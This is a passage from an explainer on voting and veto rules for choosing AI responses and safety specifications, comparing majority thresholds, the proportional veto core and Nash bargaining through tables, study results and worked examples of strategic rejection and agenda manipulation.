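| Political elections | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Priorities for kidney transplants | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Dilemmas for self-driving cars | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the artificial cases, the majority threshold passed such an option 115 times out of 600. The approval-weighted veto core never made either mistake, but the theorems already guaranteed that, so the failure rates of the simpler methods are more informative. In about one of every six sets of AI responses, a developer who relied on majority approval alone would have let through a response that a minority had strong grounds to reject.

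The approval-weighted version needed the extra test for clearly better options. In 175 of the 319 sets, everyone accepted at least one response. The majority threshold and both versions of the veto core still passed responses that someone found unacceptable in at least 132 of those sets.

The kidney and driving cases are less direct evidence because the researchers inferred people's preferences from weights on features, such as those of a possible kidney recipient, rather than asking people to rank the options. Dong and colleagues also assume that everyone answers truthfully.

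### Between a majority vote and a unanimous bargain

Under majority rule, a group cannot block any option until it is a majority, while a unanimous bargain lets any one party block everything. Veto rules fall between the two because a group's blocking power grows with its size. The table shows the share of options that a united group can block even if everyone else accepts all of them.

| Group's share of the population | Majority threshold | Veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Unanimous bargain |
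|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 11% | 100% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 67% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

This makes veto rules more practical than unanimity when there are millions of customers. One household can't eliminate a rule by claiming to hate it, as it could under Nash's formula, but a hundred thousand households with the same serious complaint still have some power.

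Researchers are exploring other positions between the extremes. *k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) and *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describe families of methods with an adjustable number that shifts power between majorities and minorities. The second also mentions uses of the proportional veto core in siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) extends the proportional veto core to sets of written statements so large that a program can only sample them. This would help if people could propose their own wording for a safety specification.

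The methods also differ in what they ask of people and in what happens when every option meets an objection.

| | Information needed | Who can block an option | When every option meets an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority voting | Which of two options each person prefers | A majority that prefers another option | In a cycle, the order of votes or a tie-break decides |
| Nash's formula | Each party's utility for every option and for disagreement | Any party that would do better without a deal | Everyone gets the disagreement point |
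| Veto core | Each person's ranking and list of acceptable options | A united group, for roughly its share of the options | At least one option always passes, even if few accept it |
| Approval-weighted veto core | The same | A united minority for somewhat more than its share, and a majority for any option its members reject | Possibly nothing passes, and someone must decide what happens next |

Veto rules need less information than Nash's formula. Nobody has to measure how strongly group 2 prefers B to A, or compare that with group 3's preference. But people have to say which rules they can accept, and they can misreport this. Suppose group 3 could accept any rule worth at least 3 to it. All three groups would then accept B, and B alone would pass the approval-weighted test. If group 3 instead claims it can accept only C, nothing passes, and it can hold out for a better offer.

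Whether a group gains by rejecting every rule depends on what happens when nothing passes. If today's operators carry on, a group that is comfortable with them has a reason to reject everything. The fallback therefore matters as much as the disagreement point does in a bargain. For a safety specification, passing nothing may also be the right result. Bachmann and colleagues list whether to build an AI system at all as the first decision people should make together, and having no acceptable rules is a good reason to wait.

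Whoever writes the list of options also keeps some power under a veto rule, because the rule measures an objection by counting how many options people prefer. Suppose an engineer adds rule D, which all three groups like less than A. Each group can now block the rule it ranks last, so group 1 blocks C, group 2 blocks D and group 3 blocks B. Only A is left in the veto core, although two of the three groups find it unacceptable. The approval-weighted version prevents this particular trick by blocking A as well. Adding D would have changed nothing under Nash's formula.

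A veto rule also leaves the final choice open when several options pass. The board that writes the grid's specification could first exclude every rule that a large enough group finds unacceptable, then vote or bargain over the rest. It could tell customers which group's objection excluded each rejected rule. It could also say that no group objected strongly enough to block the remaining rules, without claiming that the people as a whole wanted any of them.
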